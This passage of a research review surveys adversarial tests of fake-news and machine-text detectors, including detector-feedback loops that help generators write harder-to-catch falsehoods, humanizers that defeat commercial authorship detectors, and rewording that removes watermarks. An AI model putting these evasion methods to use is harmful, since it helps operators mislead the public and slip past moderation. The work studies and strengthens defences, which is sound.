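If rewriting works by changing the tone, a detector might learn to ignore tone. In *Adversarial Style Augmentation via Large Language Model for Robust Fake News Detection*, Park, Han and colleagues (2024) tried to teach a detector to do this with AdStyle, a method that augments the training data with copies of the articles in new styles, keeping the same labels.

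In each of AdStyle's ten rounds, a language model reads a list of earlier styles and how much each one confused the detector, then proposes 30 new styles. The system tries these on 30 training articles and looks for styles that bring the detector's AUROC close to 0.5. It avoids those that push AUROC far below that, because a reliably wrong detector suggests that the rewriting has changed the content too. The system then keeps three styles that confuse the detector, preserve the meaning and differ from one another. It rewrites the whole training set in those styles and trains the detector on the rewrites and the originals.

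Some of the styles, such as surreal horror, were ones that no propagandist would choose. They seem to have helped anyway, probably because they exposed the detector to unfamiliar kinds of sentences. The researchers tested the detector on articles that GPT-3.5-Turbo had rewritten in the style of four publications, including CNN and the *National Enquirer*. On political claims from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, an ordinary detector had an AUROC of 0.855 on these rewrites, and AdStyle's had 0.940. AdStyle's detector also did slightly better on articles that nobody had rewritten, with 0.946 against 0.936. The gain on GossipCop was smaller, from 0.845 to 0.872.

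Much of this gain came from the detector's feedback. When the researchers withheld the list of earlier styles and scores from the language model, AUROC on the PolitiFact rewrites dropped to 0.883, which removed two-thirds of the gain. The detector was still training on newly invented styles, but the language model could no longer aim them at the detector's weaknesses. This is some of the clearest evidence that a feedback loop can improve a detector more than varied examples alone can.

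Park and colleagues also trained a veracity detector on rewrites from a paraphraser trained adversarially to hide machine authorship, as in RADAR (2023). With the full PolitiFact training set, it scored 0.857, almost the same as the ordinary detector. Training on such rewrites apparently does little to help a detector recognise false claims.

The PolitiFact collection has only 774 articles, a fifth of them used for testing, so small differences in these scores mean little. AdStyle also assumes that the attacker changes the style but not the facts.

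### When the generator changes the facts

A detector that ignores style still has to determine whether a claim is true, and a language model has no information about events after its training. The usual remedy is retrieval, in which the system searches for related news articles and gives them to the detector as evidence along with the item it has to judge.

Chen, Huang and Dhingra (2024), in *Real-time Factuality Assessment from Adversarial Feedback*, tested how well this works against a generator that is given the detector's reasoning. They took 431 NBC News stories from the first two weeks of March 2024, after their models' training data ended. GPT-4o wrote eight versions of each story with believable factual errors. The system discarded versions that didn't contradict the original or that changed too much of it, then kept the one that a GPT-4o detector rated most plausible. The detector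 explained what was wrong with that version, and the generator used the explanation in its next attempt, for six rounds in all.

One story reported a low turnout in Iran's parliamentary election, the first since mass protests in 2022. The generator first moved the election to Saudi Arabia, and the detector flagged the story because Saudi Arabia has no elected parliament. Two rounds later, the generator set the story in Iran again but gave fuel prices as the cause of the protests. The retrieved articles gave the real cause, and the detector rated the story 3.52 out of 10 for plausibility. By the fifth round, the generator used a more obscure false cause, connected with a building collapse, and the rating was 9.17.

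The table shows the detector's AUROC at the start and end of this process, depending on the evidence it received.

| Evidence for the detector | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.585 | 0.488 |
| Archive of 811,000 news articles | 0.824 | 0.649 |
| Google search results | 0.931 | 0.861 |

The detector without evidence was barely better than guessing from the start. AUROC fell most, by 17.5 points, for the detector that used the news archive, which was the version the generator had trained against. The detector that used Google results lost only 7 points. A platform may therefore gain some protection by consulting sources that are unavailable to the detector an operator trains its generator against. People with access to Google could also still check the fakes, and correctly judged 99% of a sample of 100 items from the last round.

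Chen and colleagues summarise one of their findings as "Stronger defenders enable stronger attackers." After six rounds of explanations, AUROC was 0.649 when the detector providing them could retrieve from the archive and 0.714 when it had no retrieval. The explanations from the detector with retrieval were a better guide to which false claims the generator should drop.

Chen and colleagues' generator could introduce any error, so it moved from a false claim that the evidence refuted to one that the evidence hardly covered. Many operators can't change their lie this way. An operator who wants Marlbeck's residents to distrust their water can't switch to an obscure mistake about the date of a council meeting. The 17.5-point fall probably overstates what such an operator could achieve, although it may be realistic for one who only wants to fill a news site with plausible falsehoods. The detector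 was never retrained, so the experiment covers only the attacker's half of the contest.

### Five rounds with evidence on both sides

*RADAR* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used Chen and colleagues' benchmark and added the missing half. Its system detects false claims and is unrelated to the 2023 system of the same name, which detected machine-written text.

The generator is a small language model that rewrites the same 500 real articles in each of five rounds. For each article, it retrieves three related news passages as examples of journalistic style. It then introduces one of five kinds of error, chosen at random, such as a false cause or a reversed outcome. The detector, a lighter model, retrieves three passages related to the article it is judging and estimates the probability that the article is real.

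When the detector gives a fake a probability of 50% or less, the generator receives feedback in words. The system identifies the five words that most influenced the detector's score, and a language model uses them to write a list of likely giveaways and suggested changes. In one example, the generator blamed an explosion on a faulty gas line, although the police had said the cause was still unknown. The feedback criticised the invented cause and the vague reference to an inspector.

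Fakes that the detector rates as more than 60% likely to be real become examples for the generator to imitate, and one of them is also used for a small update to the generator's weights. The detector trains further on the round's 500 fakes and 500 newly sampled real articles before the next round begins.

To isolate the effect of co-training, the researchers also trained detectors in five instalments on fakes from a generator that never changed. They repeated the comparison with three different generators, and tested all the detectors both on the benchmark and on fakes from GPT-5.3 Instant, an OpenAI model that had no part in the training. These are the AUROCs with retrieval:

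| Generator used in training | Benchmark, fixed generator | Benchmark, co-trained | GPT-5.3 Instant, fixed generator | GPT-5.3 Instant, co-trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.714 | 0.742 | 0.639 | 0.692 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 0.683 | 0.751 | 0.632 | 0.694 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 0.699 | 0.756 | 0.665 | 0.696 |

Co-training did better in all six comparisons, by 3 to 7 points. However, Ma and colleagues used only one benchmark and didn't repeat the training with different random starting points, so they can't say how much the scores vary by chance, and the smallest gaps could be luck. The agreement across all six comparisons is more persuasive, although they aren't independent, because the two tests use the same detectors.

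An AUROC of 0.75 is also still weak. If the scores of real and fake articles follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with that AUROC catches about 9% of fakes when it wrongly flags 1% of real articles. At the same false positive rate, a detector with an AUROC of 0.70, typical of those trained against a fixed generator, catches about 6%. Co-training would therefore help a platform catch roughly three more fakes in every hundred.

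Retrieved evidence made a bigger difference than co-training. Without evidence, the co-trained detectors scored between 0.597 and 0.684 on the benchmark, 7 to 15 points lower than with it. Giving the detector five passages instead of three lowered scores by 3 to 6 points, perhaps because the extra passages were less relevant. The paper's main results use three passages, and choosing that number after comparing the alternatives may have inflated those results slightly.

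Retrieval helps only when there is something relevant to retrieve. Ma and colleagues grouped the test articles by how much wording they shared with the closest retrieved passage. In the group with the least overlap, AUROC was 0.609 with or without retrieval. In the other three groups, retrieval added 9 to 11 points. The Marlbeck post would probably belong to the first group, because newspapers seldom report on routine lead tests at a small-town water plant. The plant's published readings would refute the post, but a news archive is unlikely to contain them. Local rumours and breaking stories in their first hours are therefore hard for this kind of detector, however many rounds it has trained for.

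### Attackers outside the loop

Against GPT-5.3 Instant, the co-trained detectors scored 5 to 6 points lower than on the main benchmark but kept their lead, so they had learned more than the patterns of one small generator. Park and colleagues found something similar when they used Gemini-Pro instead of GPT-3.5-Turbo as the attacking model. AdStyle's AUROC on the PolitiFact rewrites was 0.912, compared with 0.831 for the ordinary detector.

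Neither of these outside models could adapt to the detector. GPT-5.3 Instant received some sample rewrites and then altered each article without learning how the detector had scored the result, whereas an adaptive attacker would have used the score to try again. Park and colleagues came closer with a paraphraser that had gone through adversarial training on the same articles, and AdStyle still led, 0.921 to 0.831. But they don't say that the paraphraser was trained against the finished AdStyle detector, which would have been a harder test.

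Wei and colleagues point out that many tests of attacks assume inside access, a generous number of attempts or repeated feedback, while real operators often have little of any of these. During training, SALF's generator receives a full transcript of the debate about each article, and the 2026 RADAR's generator receives the words that led to its detection. Both systems therefore train the detector against an opponent that has more information than a typical operator, then mostly test it against one that gets no feedback. An operator who can see which posts stay up gets some feedback, but less than these generators do in training.

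A better test would freeze the finished detector and give a new generator a limited number of attempts to evade it, with no feedback except whether each post was removed. The detector would then retrain on the posts it had caught, as a platform's detector would, and the researchers would measure how much recall it regained at a fixed false positive rate. The test would also need to include fakes from earlier rounds, because the 2026 RADAR's detector trains each round on the newest fakes and may gradually lose its ability to recognise older ones.

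Chen and colleagues offer a hint of how much the type of feedback matters. After two rounds, the detector with the news archive had an AUROC of 0.769 if the generator had received the detector's explanations, and 0.820 if the system had used only the detector's scores to choose among rewrites. Withholding the explanations kept the detector's AUROC about 0.05 higher. But fact-checkers publish their reasons, and so does a responder that explains to readers how a post misleads them. If the note under the Marlbeck post cites the plant's lead readings for March and April, the operator can read it too and make the next rumour about something the plant doesn't publish.

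## Tests of text detectors against writers who try to evade them

In most co-training experiments, the same researchers build both the generator and the detector. Outside the laboratory, some companies sell detectors and others sell humanizers, which are tools that rewrite machine text so that detectors classify it as human writing. Nearly all of these detectors assess whether a machine wrote the text, not whether its claims are true.

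### How authorship detectors work

Some authorship detectors are classifiers trained on labelled examples of human and machine writing. In *Detecting the Machine*, Baidya, Baidya and Chawla (2026) trained five of these on each of two collections of answers to questions. One collection paired 23,363 human answers with answers from ChatGPT, and the other paired 15,000 with answers from Mistral-7B, a small open model. The researchers matched the lengths of the human and machine answers, because chatbots tend to write longer answers than people do and a classifier could otherwise have succeeded by counting words. On new answers from the collection they had trained on, all five classifiers had an AUROC of at least 0.994. All of them did worse on the other collection, where a different model had written the machine answers.

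A classifier may rely on any difference between its human and machine examples, including an accidental one. *Humanized but Still True?* (Wang, Zhu and Chen, 2026) cites a finding that line breaks alone distinguished human from machine text in several collections of scientific writing.

Other detectors need no labelled examples. They use a language model to measure how predictable a text is, because generators tend to choose likely words. The usual measure is perplexity, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean of the probabilities that the model gave to each word. Suppose it gives the last three words of the Marlbeck post, "to keep quiet", probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Their product is 1/64, whose cube root is 1/4, so the perplexity is 4. This is the same perplexity as if each word had been one of four equally likely options.

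People write predictable sentences too, so newer detectors adjust for context. Fast-DetectGPT compares each word's probability with the probabilities of alternative words. Binoculars divides the text's perplexity by a measure of how unlikely one language model's predictions at the same points are according to a second model.

Rewriting can defeat a predictability test by swapping a few likely words for unlikely ones. If the Marlbeck post ended "to keep schtum", and the model gave "schtum" a probability of 0.001, the perplexity of those three words would rise from 4 to 20. Classifiers are vulnerable because they have learned the patterns of particular generators, which a rewriter replaces with its own.

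Detectors can miss rewritten text even when the rewriter isn't trying to deceive anyone. Wang and colleagues cite a benchmark in which Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars caught 91–94% of text that a model had written from scratch, at a false positive rate of 1%. They caught only 15–31% of human text that a model had rewritten. These two detectors fell short because they measure something a rewrite easily changes, not because of the mathematical limit on detection from a single text, which applies to every possible detector.

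### What the detectors recognise

A base model has learned to continue text but hasn't had the further training that turns it into a chatbot. *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* gave both kinds of model the first sentence of a passage and scored only what they wrote next. When the opening was human-written, the commercial detector GPTZero gave continuations by the base version of Llama-3-8B an average 96.7% probability of being human, compared with 30.3% for the chatbot version. Pangram, another commercial detector, gave the base version 98.8% and the chatbot version 17.1%. Nobody had designed or instructed the base model to evade detection.

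The researchers conclude that current detectors mostly recognise traces of chatbot training, and to some extent the surrounding text, since continuations looked slightly more human after a human-written opening. They also found that further training on ordinary text, without using a detector, was enough to make a model's output look human again. This would explain why the training on social media posts described earlier made a generator so much harder to detect.

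A base model is hard to steer towards a message because it continues text instead of following instructions. The researchers got around this by lightly training base models to paraphrase and having them rewrite the same passage up to ten times. With each round, both detectors tended to rate the passages as more human, but the passages drifted further from their original meaning. One round was often not enough to evade the detectors. In a published example, a news story about a police training exercise had dropped to 8 out of 10 for preserved meaning after one round, while GPTZero rated it only 8.2% likely to be human and Pangram 0%.

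Detectors that rely on machine text being predictable have also failed on newer generators. Baidya and colleagues found that older models' answers were more predictable than people's, and a detector using this difference reached an AUROC of about 0.91. Wang and colleagues tested the same idea on prose by US federal agencies. They had language models rewrite each passage in a stereotypical chatbot style, with long sentences, abstract nouns and many words like "Furthermore". When the rewriting models were from 2026 (GPT-6-Luna and Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite), Fast-DetectGPT and Binoculars both had AUROCs below 0.4, which means they usually rated the machine's version as more human than the person's.

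Users could in principle reverse the verdicts of a detector that is reliably wrong. But they would have to know which generation of models had written the text, and the purpose of the test is to find out who or what wrote it.

### Contests between separate teams

Researchers can avoid judging their own work if different people build the detectors and produce the texts meant to evade them. PAN and ELOQUENT, two series of research competitions held at the European conference CLEF, have paired their tasks since 2024 under the name Voight-Kampff, after the test for androids in the film *Blade Runner*. Teams at PAN build detectors, and teams at ELOQUENT submit machine-written texts meant to pass as human.

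In 2024, PAN gave detectors pairs of texts, one written by a person and one by a machine, and had them pick the human one. A detector can do this by comparing its scores for the two texts, without a threshold, so its accuracy on random pairs equals its AUROC. The following year, PAN had detectors classify single texts, which is closer to a platform's job because a platform has no matching human post for comparison.

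Public leaderboards now run a similar contest between commercial products every month. In the October 2026 round that Wang and colleagues analysed, 11 humanizers each rewrote 33 machine-written texts, including essays, marketing copy and news articles. Seven commercial detectors then estimated the probability that a person had written each rewrite. The average probability across the detectors ranged from 0.13 for the least successful humanizer to 0.96 for the most successful.

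### Why the results disagree

*Why AI Detection Fails for Academic Integrity* (Karr, Khvatskii and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the most complete failures of commercial detectors. The researchers collected 642 abstracts of papers in chemistry, computer science, political science and theology. Gemini 3 Flash produced three versions of each: one edited from the abstract alone, one edited with the full article as context, and one written from scratch using the article. A commercial humanizer, Undetectable AI, then rewrote all of these texts.

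The table covers abstracts from 2013–2015, before chatbots existed, so any flag on an original is a false positive. The researchers tested three detectors: Pangram, GPTZero and GPT-5 Nano, a general language model. They counted a text as flagged if it scored 0.50 or higher.

| | Pangram | GPTZero | GPT-5 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human abstracts flagged | 0.0% | 0.0% | 46.7% |
| Machine versions missed | 19.4% | 44.2% | 35.1% |
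| Machine versions missed after humanizing | 98.5% | 96.0% | 30.5% |

GPT-5 Nano flagged 69.5% of the machine versions of the abstracts after humanizing, which makes it look like the only detector to withstand the humanizer. But it also flagged nearly half of the human abstracts, a rate only 23 percentage points lower.

Other studies have found that rewriting weakens detection much less, or even improves it. Wang and colleagues cite one in which plain paraphrasing made text easier for Fast-DetectGPT to flag, while paraphrasing guided by a detector evaded even robust detectors. Much of the difference depends on which tool does the rewriting. A chatbot asked to paraphrase adds more of its own style, whereas companies design humanizers to remove that style. In Karr and colleagues' study, Pangram caught most of the abstracts that Gemini had rewritten, but missed almost all of the same abstracts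 once the humanizer had rewritten them too.

The same detection results can look much better by one metric than by another. Pangram separated the 2013–2015 originals from Gemini's light edits with an AUROC of 0.98, meaning that a randomly chosen edit would nearly always score higher than a randomly chosen original. But many edits still scored below the threshold of 0.50, so Pangram flagged only 64% of them.

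Pangram's average score for humanized recent abstracts was 0.03 to 0.04, so lowering the threshold from 0.50 to 0.40 would catch few more of them. A much lower threshold might catch some if untouched human abstracts scored even lower, but we can't tell from the miss rate at 0.50 whether they did. The 96% miss rate is therefore evidence of how the detector might perform for its customers, but weaker evidence of how much information remains in the text to identify it as AI-written.

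Pangram's flag rate also varied by subject. Among original abstracts from 2023–2025, it flagged 2.1% in chemistry and 26.6% in theology. Some of these authors may have used AI, so some flags may be correct. But abstracts with long words and academic vocabulary tended to score higher, and those with numbers and symbols tended to score lower.

The same humanizer can produce opposite results in different tests. Undetectable AI got nearly everything past Pangram and GPTZero in Karr and colleagues' test, but a tool listed under that name came last in the October leaderboard, with an average human probability of 0.13. The detectors' developers may have trained them on its output in the meantime, which would be a case of detectors catching up with a humanizer. But the leaderboard also used different texts, more detectors, and possibly another version or setting of the humanizer. Submitting the same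 saved rewrites to each detector every month would show how much of the change came from the detectors.

Karr and colleagues also found that detectors can flag text by people who aren't trying to hide anything. Pangram flagged 80% of the lightly edited abstracts from 2023–2025, compared with fewer than 4% of the humanized machine versions. The researchers had asked Gemini to improve the prose and make at least some changes, so the light edits went beyond correcting grammar. Even so, a detector could be more likely to flag a Marlbeck resident who asks a chatbot to tidy up a true complaint than an operator who pays for a humanizer.

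### Whether humanized text keeps its facts

If evasion always damaged the message, operators would have to choose between evading detectors and being understood. Leaderboards measure whether a rewrite has roughly the same meaning as the original, but this measure can miss a changed date or a dropped name. Wang and colleagues wrote a program to check such details in the October leaderboard's rewrites. Twenty of the 33 source texts contained numbers, names or quoted phrases that the program could check.

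Each humanizer changed or dropped at least one of these details in 35–65% of the 20 texts. Most changes were to quoted phrases, and many of those were harmless, such as edits to sample sentences for asking a manager for a promotion. Excluding quotations, 10 of the 11 tools still altered a number or name in at least a fifth of the texts.

| Humanizer | Numbers altered (of 56) | Names altered (of 23) | Average human probability |
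|---|---|---|---|
| WriteHuman | 13 | 8 | 0.96 |
| UndetectedGPT | 7 | 1 | 0.87 |
| HIX Bypass | 3 | 0 | 0.77 |
| Undetectable AI | 5 | 1 | 0.13 |

The tool that evaded detectors best was also the least accurate of these four, but Undetectable AI made more errors than HIX Bypass and evaded detection far less often. Across all 11 tools, the correlation between keeping details and evading detection was −0.46, with a confidence interval from −0.65 to 0.08. With so few tools, that is too uncertain to establish a trade-off. The researchers separately tested an open humanizer on the federal agency texts, and it kept at least 97% of numbers and names. Only AI systems checked the accuracy of the program that flagged changes, and they found that some of the flagged changes were arguably harmless, such as "two decades" becoming "twenty years".

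Errors like these would not matter much to many operators. The Marlbeck post has one checkable detail, the month when lead testing supposedly stopped, and the rumour would work as well with May as with March. An attentive reader might notice, though, if forty accounts gave different months. Garbled names and altered quotations would do more damage to an operation that imitates a newspaper.

### Detectors that look past style

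Humanizers mostly change a text's wording and leave its ideas in place. *Triospect* (Bao, Rong and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector that exploits this. A language model produces two versions of the text. One is a plain summary that keeps the content but removes most of the style. The other keeps the phrasing but replaces the subject matter, for example by turning names and places into blanks. An existing detector such as Fast-DetectGPT scores the original and both versions, and a classifier combines the three scores.

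Bao and colleagues built a collection of 16,000 texts using six ways of disguising machine writing, including human editing and commercial tools. On the disguised texts, their detection method improved on a strong existing detector by 22.3% in AUROC and by 13% in recall at a false positive rate of 1%.

The method depends on the machine having planned the content as well as worded it. A chatbot plausibly does both when it writes a student essay from a title. But when an operator invents the rumour about lead and asks a model only for the wording, the content comes from the operator. A 21-word post also contains little planning, whoever writes it.

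A general model can also judge authorship directly. Wang and colleagues used Jev, a model that returns probabilities for a set of options, to estimate who had produced each federal agency passage. The table gives results for the chatbot-style rewrites before and after the open humanizer processed them. RADAR is the 2023 authorship detector that its developers trained against a paraphraser.

| Detector | AUROC before humanizing | AUROC after humanizing | Recall after humanizing |
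|---|---|---|---|
| Jev | 0.943 | 0.864 | 57% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.567 | 0.688 | 20% |
| Binoculars | 0.543 | 0.654 | 8% |
| RADAR | 0.717 | 0.650 | 5% |

Recall was measured at a false positive rate of 5%. Adversarial training evidently had not prepared RADAR for rewriters that appeared three years later. The two predictability tests did better after humanizing than before, another sign that rewriting doesn't always move scores the way an evader wants.

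Jev's lead is large, but its false positives would still be a problem on a platform. If 1% of posts were humanized machine text, only about one in ten flags would be correct. The researchers set the 5% threshold using the test passages, which a platform couldn't do. At a plain threshold of 0.50, Jev labeled 24% of the human passages as machine-written.

Using a more capable language model does not guarantee a more robust detector. *Verifying the robustness of automatic credibility assessment* tested systems that check facts or recognise propaganda, rumours and strongly partisan news. Attacks on a detector built on Google's Gemma were up to 27% more successful than attacks on one built on BERT, a much smaller and older model.

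Most of these authorship tests use essays, abstracts or official prose, but social media posts are shorter and more varied. Trokhymovych, Baeza-Yates and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Creation and Detection of AI-Generated Social Bot Content*, attribute detectors' failures on real platforms mainly to a lack of posts whose authorship is known for certain. By imitating an operator who impersonates real users, they produced pairs of human and machine messages in several languages and from several platforms. In *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations* (2026), detectors that use the spread of posts as well as their text also did poorly on an operator they hadn't trained on, with average F1 dropping from 0.84–0.92 to 0.52–0.55.

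### Watermarks

A watermark gives the detector a signal that doesn't depend on the generator's natural style. SynthID-Text, a system from Google DeepMind, adds this signal while the model chooses words. In a simplified version, a secret key and the four preceding words determine a mark of 0 or 1 for every possible next word, as if by tossing a coin. The model then draws two candidate words in its usual way. If only one is marked 1, the system picks that word. Otherwise, it picks between the two at random.

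Averaged over all possible keys, each word is still as likely to appear as before, so the watermark needn't make the writing worse. For any particular key, however, words marked 1 become more common. When the candidates are two different words, the winner has the mark 1 three times in four. When both draws produce the same word, the chance remains one in two. Therefore:

Share of words marked 1 = 1/2 + (1 − c)/4

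Here c is the probability that both draws produce the same word. If c is 0.5, the share is 0.625. If the next word is certain, as in the middle of a well-known quotation, c is 1 and the watermark disappears.

Anyone with the key can recompute the marks and count them. A human text of 200 words should contain about 100 words marked 1, and a watermarked text about 125. Flagging every text with 117 or more would catch 89% of watermarked texts and about 1% of human ones. This false positive rate doesn't depend on how a person writes, because the marks are assigned at random. Non-native speakers and theologians are therefore no more likely to be flagged than anyone else, a guarantee that none of the style-based detectors offers.

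Watermarks are much harder to detect in short texts. At a similar false positive rate, the simplified test would catch only about 14% of watermarked posts that are 21 words long, like the Marlbeck post. The full system runs a knockout tournament between many candidate words at each step, with a new set of marks in every round, so each word carries more evidence. Detection still requires a long enough text and enough freedom in the choice of words.

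Bao and colleagues note that rewording also damages the watermark. Each mark depends on the chosen word and the four before it. If someone replaces a random fifth of the words, the chance that all five survive is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. In the 200-word example, the expected number of words marked 1 falls from 125 to 108, and recall falls from 89% to about 12%. Having another model rewrite the whole text would remove nearly all the signal.

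### Records of past outputs

The company that runs a generator could also store the model's output and search it when somebody submits a suspicious text. If the search compares meaning instead of exact wording, it can match a paraphrase to its original. This can work even after a humanizer has erased the watermark, as long as the message is intact.

A company that checks posts against records of the text its model has generated can get false matches, because people often say the same things independently. If a short innocent post had a one-in-ten-million chance of matching any unrelated record, it would match an average of 100 in a collection of a billion. The company would have to require closer matches for short posts, and a modest rewrite could then be enough to avoid detection. Long articles with distinctive details are easier to trace. The company would also have to store the private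 work of every honest customer, and a match may show only that an operator copied something a customer had published.

Each company can search only its own records, but operators sometimes use several companies' models in one campaign. A shared search service would solve this problem, but if it were open to everyone, operators could use it to check their rewrites before posting them, as they could with a public watermark test.

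Watermarking and company record-keeping both need the cooperation of whoever runs the generator, as Baidya and colleagues point out for watermarks. An operator can avoid both by downloading an open model and running it privately.

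## Tests of teams of models that check claims together

An authorship detector can at best show that a machine wrote the Marlbeck post. Somebody still has to find out whether the plant stopped testing for lead, which means picking out the claim, searching for evidence, weighing it, reaching a verdict and writing a correction. Many designers divide these jobs among "agents", which are separate language models or separate calls to the same model.

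A small, cheap model may be good enough to pick out claims, leaving the better model for harder work. A model told to argue that a post is true may also find support that a single judge would overlook. Separating the jobs also lets the designer control what goes into each model's prompt. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that a model grading an answer shifts its grade towards any earlier grade in its prompt, even when told to ignore it.

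### One claim, several models

Pavlíček and colleagues built the Tribunal, a system in which ordinary software checks the models' work and works out the verdict. Suppose one model has found two claims in the Marlbeck post: that the plant stopped testing for lead in March, and that managers told the staff to keep quiet. Another has retrieved the plant's table of lead readings and a newspaper story about a lead scare eight years ago.

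Two models, the Advocate and the Challenger, read the first claim and the evidence separately. Each proposes quotations and labels them as supporting or contradicting the claim. The Advocate offers the old newspaper story as support, and the Challenger offers a lead reading from April. A program catches invented quotations by checking that each one appears in its source.

A third model, the Auditor, classifies the quotations without access to those labels. It labels the old story irrelevant and the April reading contradictory. The program accepts the April reading because the Auditor and the Challenger agree on it. A March reading might not have been enough, since the plant could have taken it just before testing stopped.

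The program then applies a fixed rule, marking a claim as refuted if at least one accepted quotation contradicts it and none supports it. If the program has accepted no quotations, the Tribunal abstains. It would abstain on the second claim because lead readings don't show what managers told the staff. A final model writes an explanation of the result, which a responder could turn into a note that cites the April reading and makes no claim about the managers.

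Some systems can't abstain. In *Beyond Detection* (2025), two teams of four models debate a claim, and a panel of judges scores them on five criteria. The two teams' scores on each criterion must add up to seven, which rules out a tie, so the system always calls the claim real or fake. It would have to give a verdict on the managers' supposed order even if it had no evidence.

### What debate added in three systems

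*The Truth Becomes Clearer Through Debate!* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents TruEDebate, in which two teams of GPT-4o mini agents argue over whether an article is true, much as the debaters in SALF do. A Synthesis Agent summarises the debate. An Analysis Agent, a classifier trained on labelled articles, then gives a verdict based on the debate and the article, and none of the agents looks anything up.

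The researchers tested TruEDebate on versions of GossipCop and Weibo21. The table gives macro-averaged F1 for the full system, versions with parts removed, and other detectors. BERT here is a small language model trained on the same labelled articles.

| Detector | GossipCop (English) | Weibo21 (Chinese) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini alone | 0.691 | 0.725 |
| TruEDebate without the trained classifier | 0.729 | 0.737 |
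| BERT alone | 0.765 | 0.753 |
| TruEDebate without the debate | 0.780 | 0.767 |
| ARG, the best earlier detector | 0.790 | 0.784 |
| Full TruEDebate | 0.803 | 0.795 |

The full system classified about 18 more of the 1,258 English articles correctly than ARG did, and about 23 more of the 1,951 Chinese ones. Most of its accuracy came from the trained classifier, without which the debating models did worse than BERT. Adding the debate to the rest of the system raised F1 by 0.023 in English and 0.028 in Chinese. The small lead over ARG depended on which model did the debating. With two sizes of Llama 3.1 in place of GPT-4o mini, the English scores were 0.787 and 0.790, no better than ARG's.

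The Synthesis Agent's instructions tell it to consider tone and emotional language, which SALF's generator learned to change. They also tell it to check whether other reliable channels can confirm the story, although it has no access to such channels.

Lakara, Channing and colleagues (2024) designed LLM-Consensus, since renamed MAD-Sherlock, to recognise genuine photographs with misleading captions. It does have access to outside sources. A reverse image search finds up to three web pages that contain the photograph, and a language model summarises them. Two or more copies of GPT-4o each form an opinion, then exchange arguments until they agree or have completed three rounds.

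These debaters can change their positions, whereas those in TruEDebate and SALF have to defend fixed sides. In preliminary tests with a smaller model, debaters that could change their positions were right 77.1% of the time even without search results, compared with 66.7% for debaters that had to defend a side before a judge.

The full system's accuracy was 90.8% on NewsCLIPpings, a collection that pairs news photographs with correct or mismatched captions. The best earlier system scored 88.4%. On two smaller collections, VERITE and MMFakeBench, it scored 85.2% and 83.8%, compared with 82.0% and 78.0% for the best earlier system. The researchers also measured how much the search and the debate each contributed on NewsCLIPpings:

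| | Without search results | With search results |
|---|---|---|
| One GPT-4o | 70.7% | 86.0% |
| Debating copies of GPT-4o | 90.2% | 90.8% |

The debate added 4.8 points with search results and almost 20 points without them. The second gain is surprisingly large, but better instructions may account for some of it, since the debaters' prompts also told them to look for clues such as watermarks, flags and dates.

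The search hardly changed the debaters' accuracy, but it changed the kind of errors they made. Recall rose from 90.1% to 99.0%. Half the test items were misleading, so the reported figures imply that the false positive rate also rose, from about 10% to 17%. If 1% of a platform's captioned photographs were misleading, only about one flag in 18 would be correct. The system takes 5 to 15 seconds and costs about $0.24 per item, or about $240,000 for a million items.

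In *Toward a Safer Web*, Aldahoul and Zaki (2025) divide the work differently. One agent collects text from web pages, a manager passes it on, and an optional topic agent sorts it by subject. A detection agent built on Llama 3.1 then searches a database of false headlines and decides whether the text repeats one. A "judge" checks that the other agents have processed all the text and sent the right warnings, but only the detection agent assesses the content.

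The test used 5,000 false and 2,000 true headlines from the fact-checking sites Snopes and PolitiFact. GPT-4o mini disguised them as multiple-choice questions, as long articles to summarise, or as passages to translate from French, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi or Chinese. The system caught 95–99% of the disguised false headlines and wrongly flagged 5–13% of the true ones.

Llama without the database caught at most 2% of the disguised fakes, but this baseline is misleading because the researchers had asked it to answer, summarise or translate the text, and counted a catch only if it refused. When they asked it directly whether undisguised headlines contained misinformation, it caught 53% of the false ones without the database and 99.8% with it.

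The database contained every false headline used in the test. The system can therefore recognise an old rumour when it returns in another language, but it would miss the Marlbeck post until somebody had debunked the post and added it to the database.

None of these three systems faced an adaptive attacker. Liu and colleagues used fixed datasets, as did Lakara and colleagues. Aldahoul and Zaki's disguises were also fixed in advance, and nobody revised the ones that failed.

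### One model with the same computing budget

A debate between three models over three rounds produces nine answers, so a fair comparison would let one model answer nine times and take the most common answer as its vote. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) made this comparison with 23 small models. Debate beat a single answer by 3 to 7 points on school mathematics, general knowledge and common-sense questions. It had no advantage over the vote on any of them, and the vote scored 2.3 points higher on the common-sense questions.

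*The Cost of Consensus* (2026) compared debate with letting a model revise its own answer without seeing any others. On hard general-knowledge questions, a Qwen model that revised alone was right 66.7% of the time and used 6,170 tokens, while debate produced the right answer 60.7% of the time and used 17,401 tokens.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) offers an explanation. Agents learn about each other's work through messages, which can lose information about the original evidence but can't add any. *PACE* (2026) cites a study of 260 set-ups in which extra agents helped less as the underlying model became more capable, and made results worse once the model alone scored above about 45%.

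Most of these comparisons used exam-style questions, but Pavlíček and colleagues used 300 real claims that fact-checking organisations had investigated. Every method received the same passages, which mixed the fact-checkers' evidence with material about other claims. The judges were open models, including two from one family with 9 billion and 27 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training).

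| Method | Correct verdicts out of 300 |
|---|---|
| One 27-billion-parameter judge | 156 |
| One 9-billion-parameter judge | 186 |
| Tribunal alone | 153–164 |
| 9-billion judge, overruled by the Tribunal where it reached a verdict | 195 |
| Vote of five readings by the 9-billion judge | 196 |

The vote and the combination of judge and Tribunal cost about the same, and their results differ by one claim. On this evidence, the combination did no better than asking a small model five times. The larger judge did worse than the small one because it declined to decide far more often, and it was no more accurate when it did decide. Pavlíček and colleagues also cite a study in which debate beat voting by 1.3 points using the same amount of computing, a difference within the margin of error.

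A vote is also easier to speed up, because all five readings can run at once, whereas a rebuttal can't be written until the argument it answers is finished. *MRAFnd* (2026) describes a method that takes less computation, in which two agents write separate reports and the system calls a third only if they disagree.

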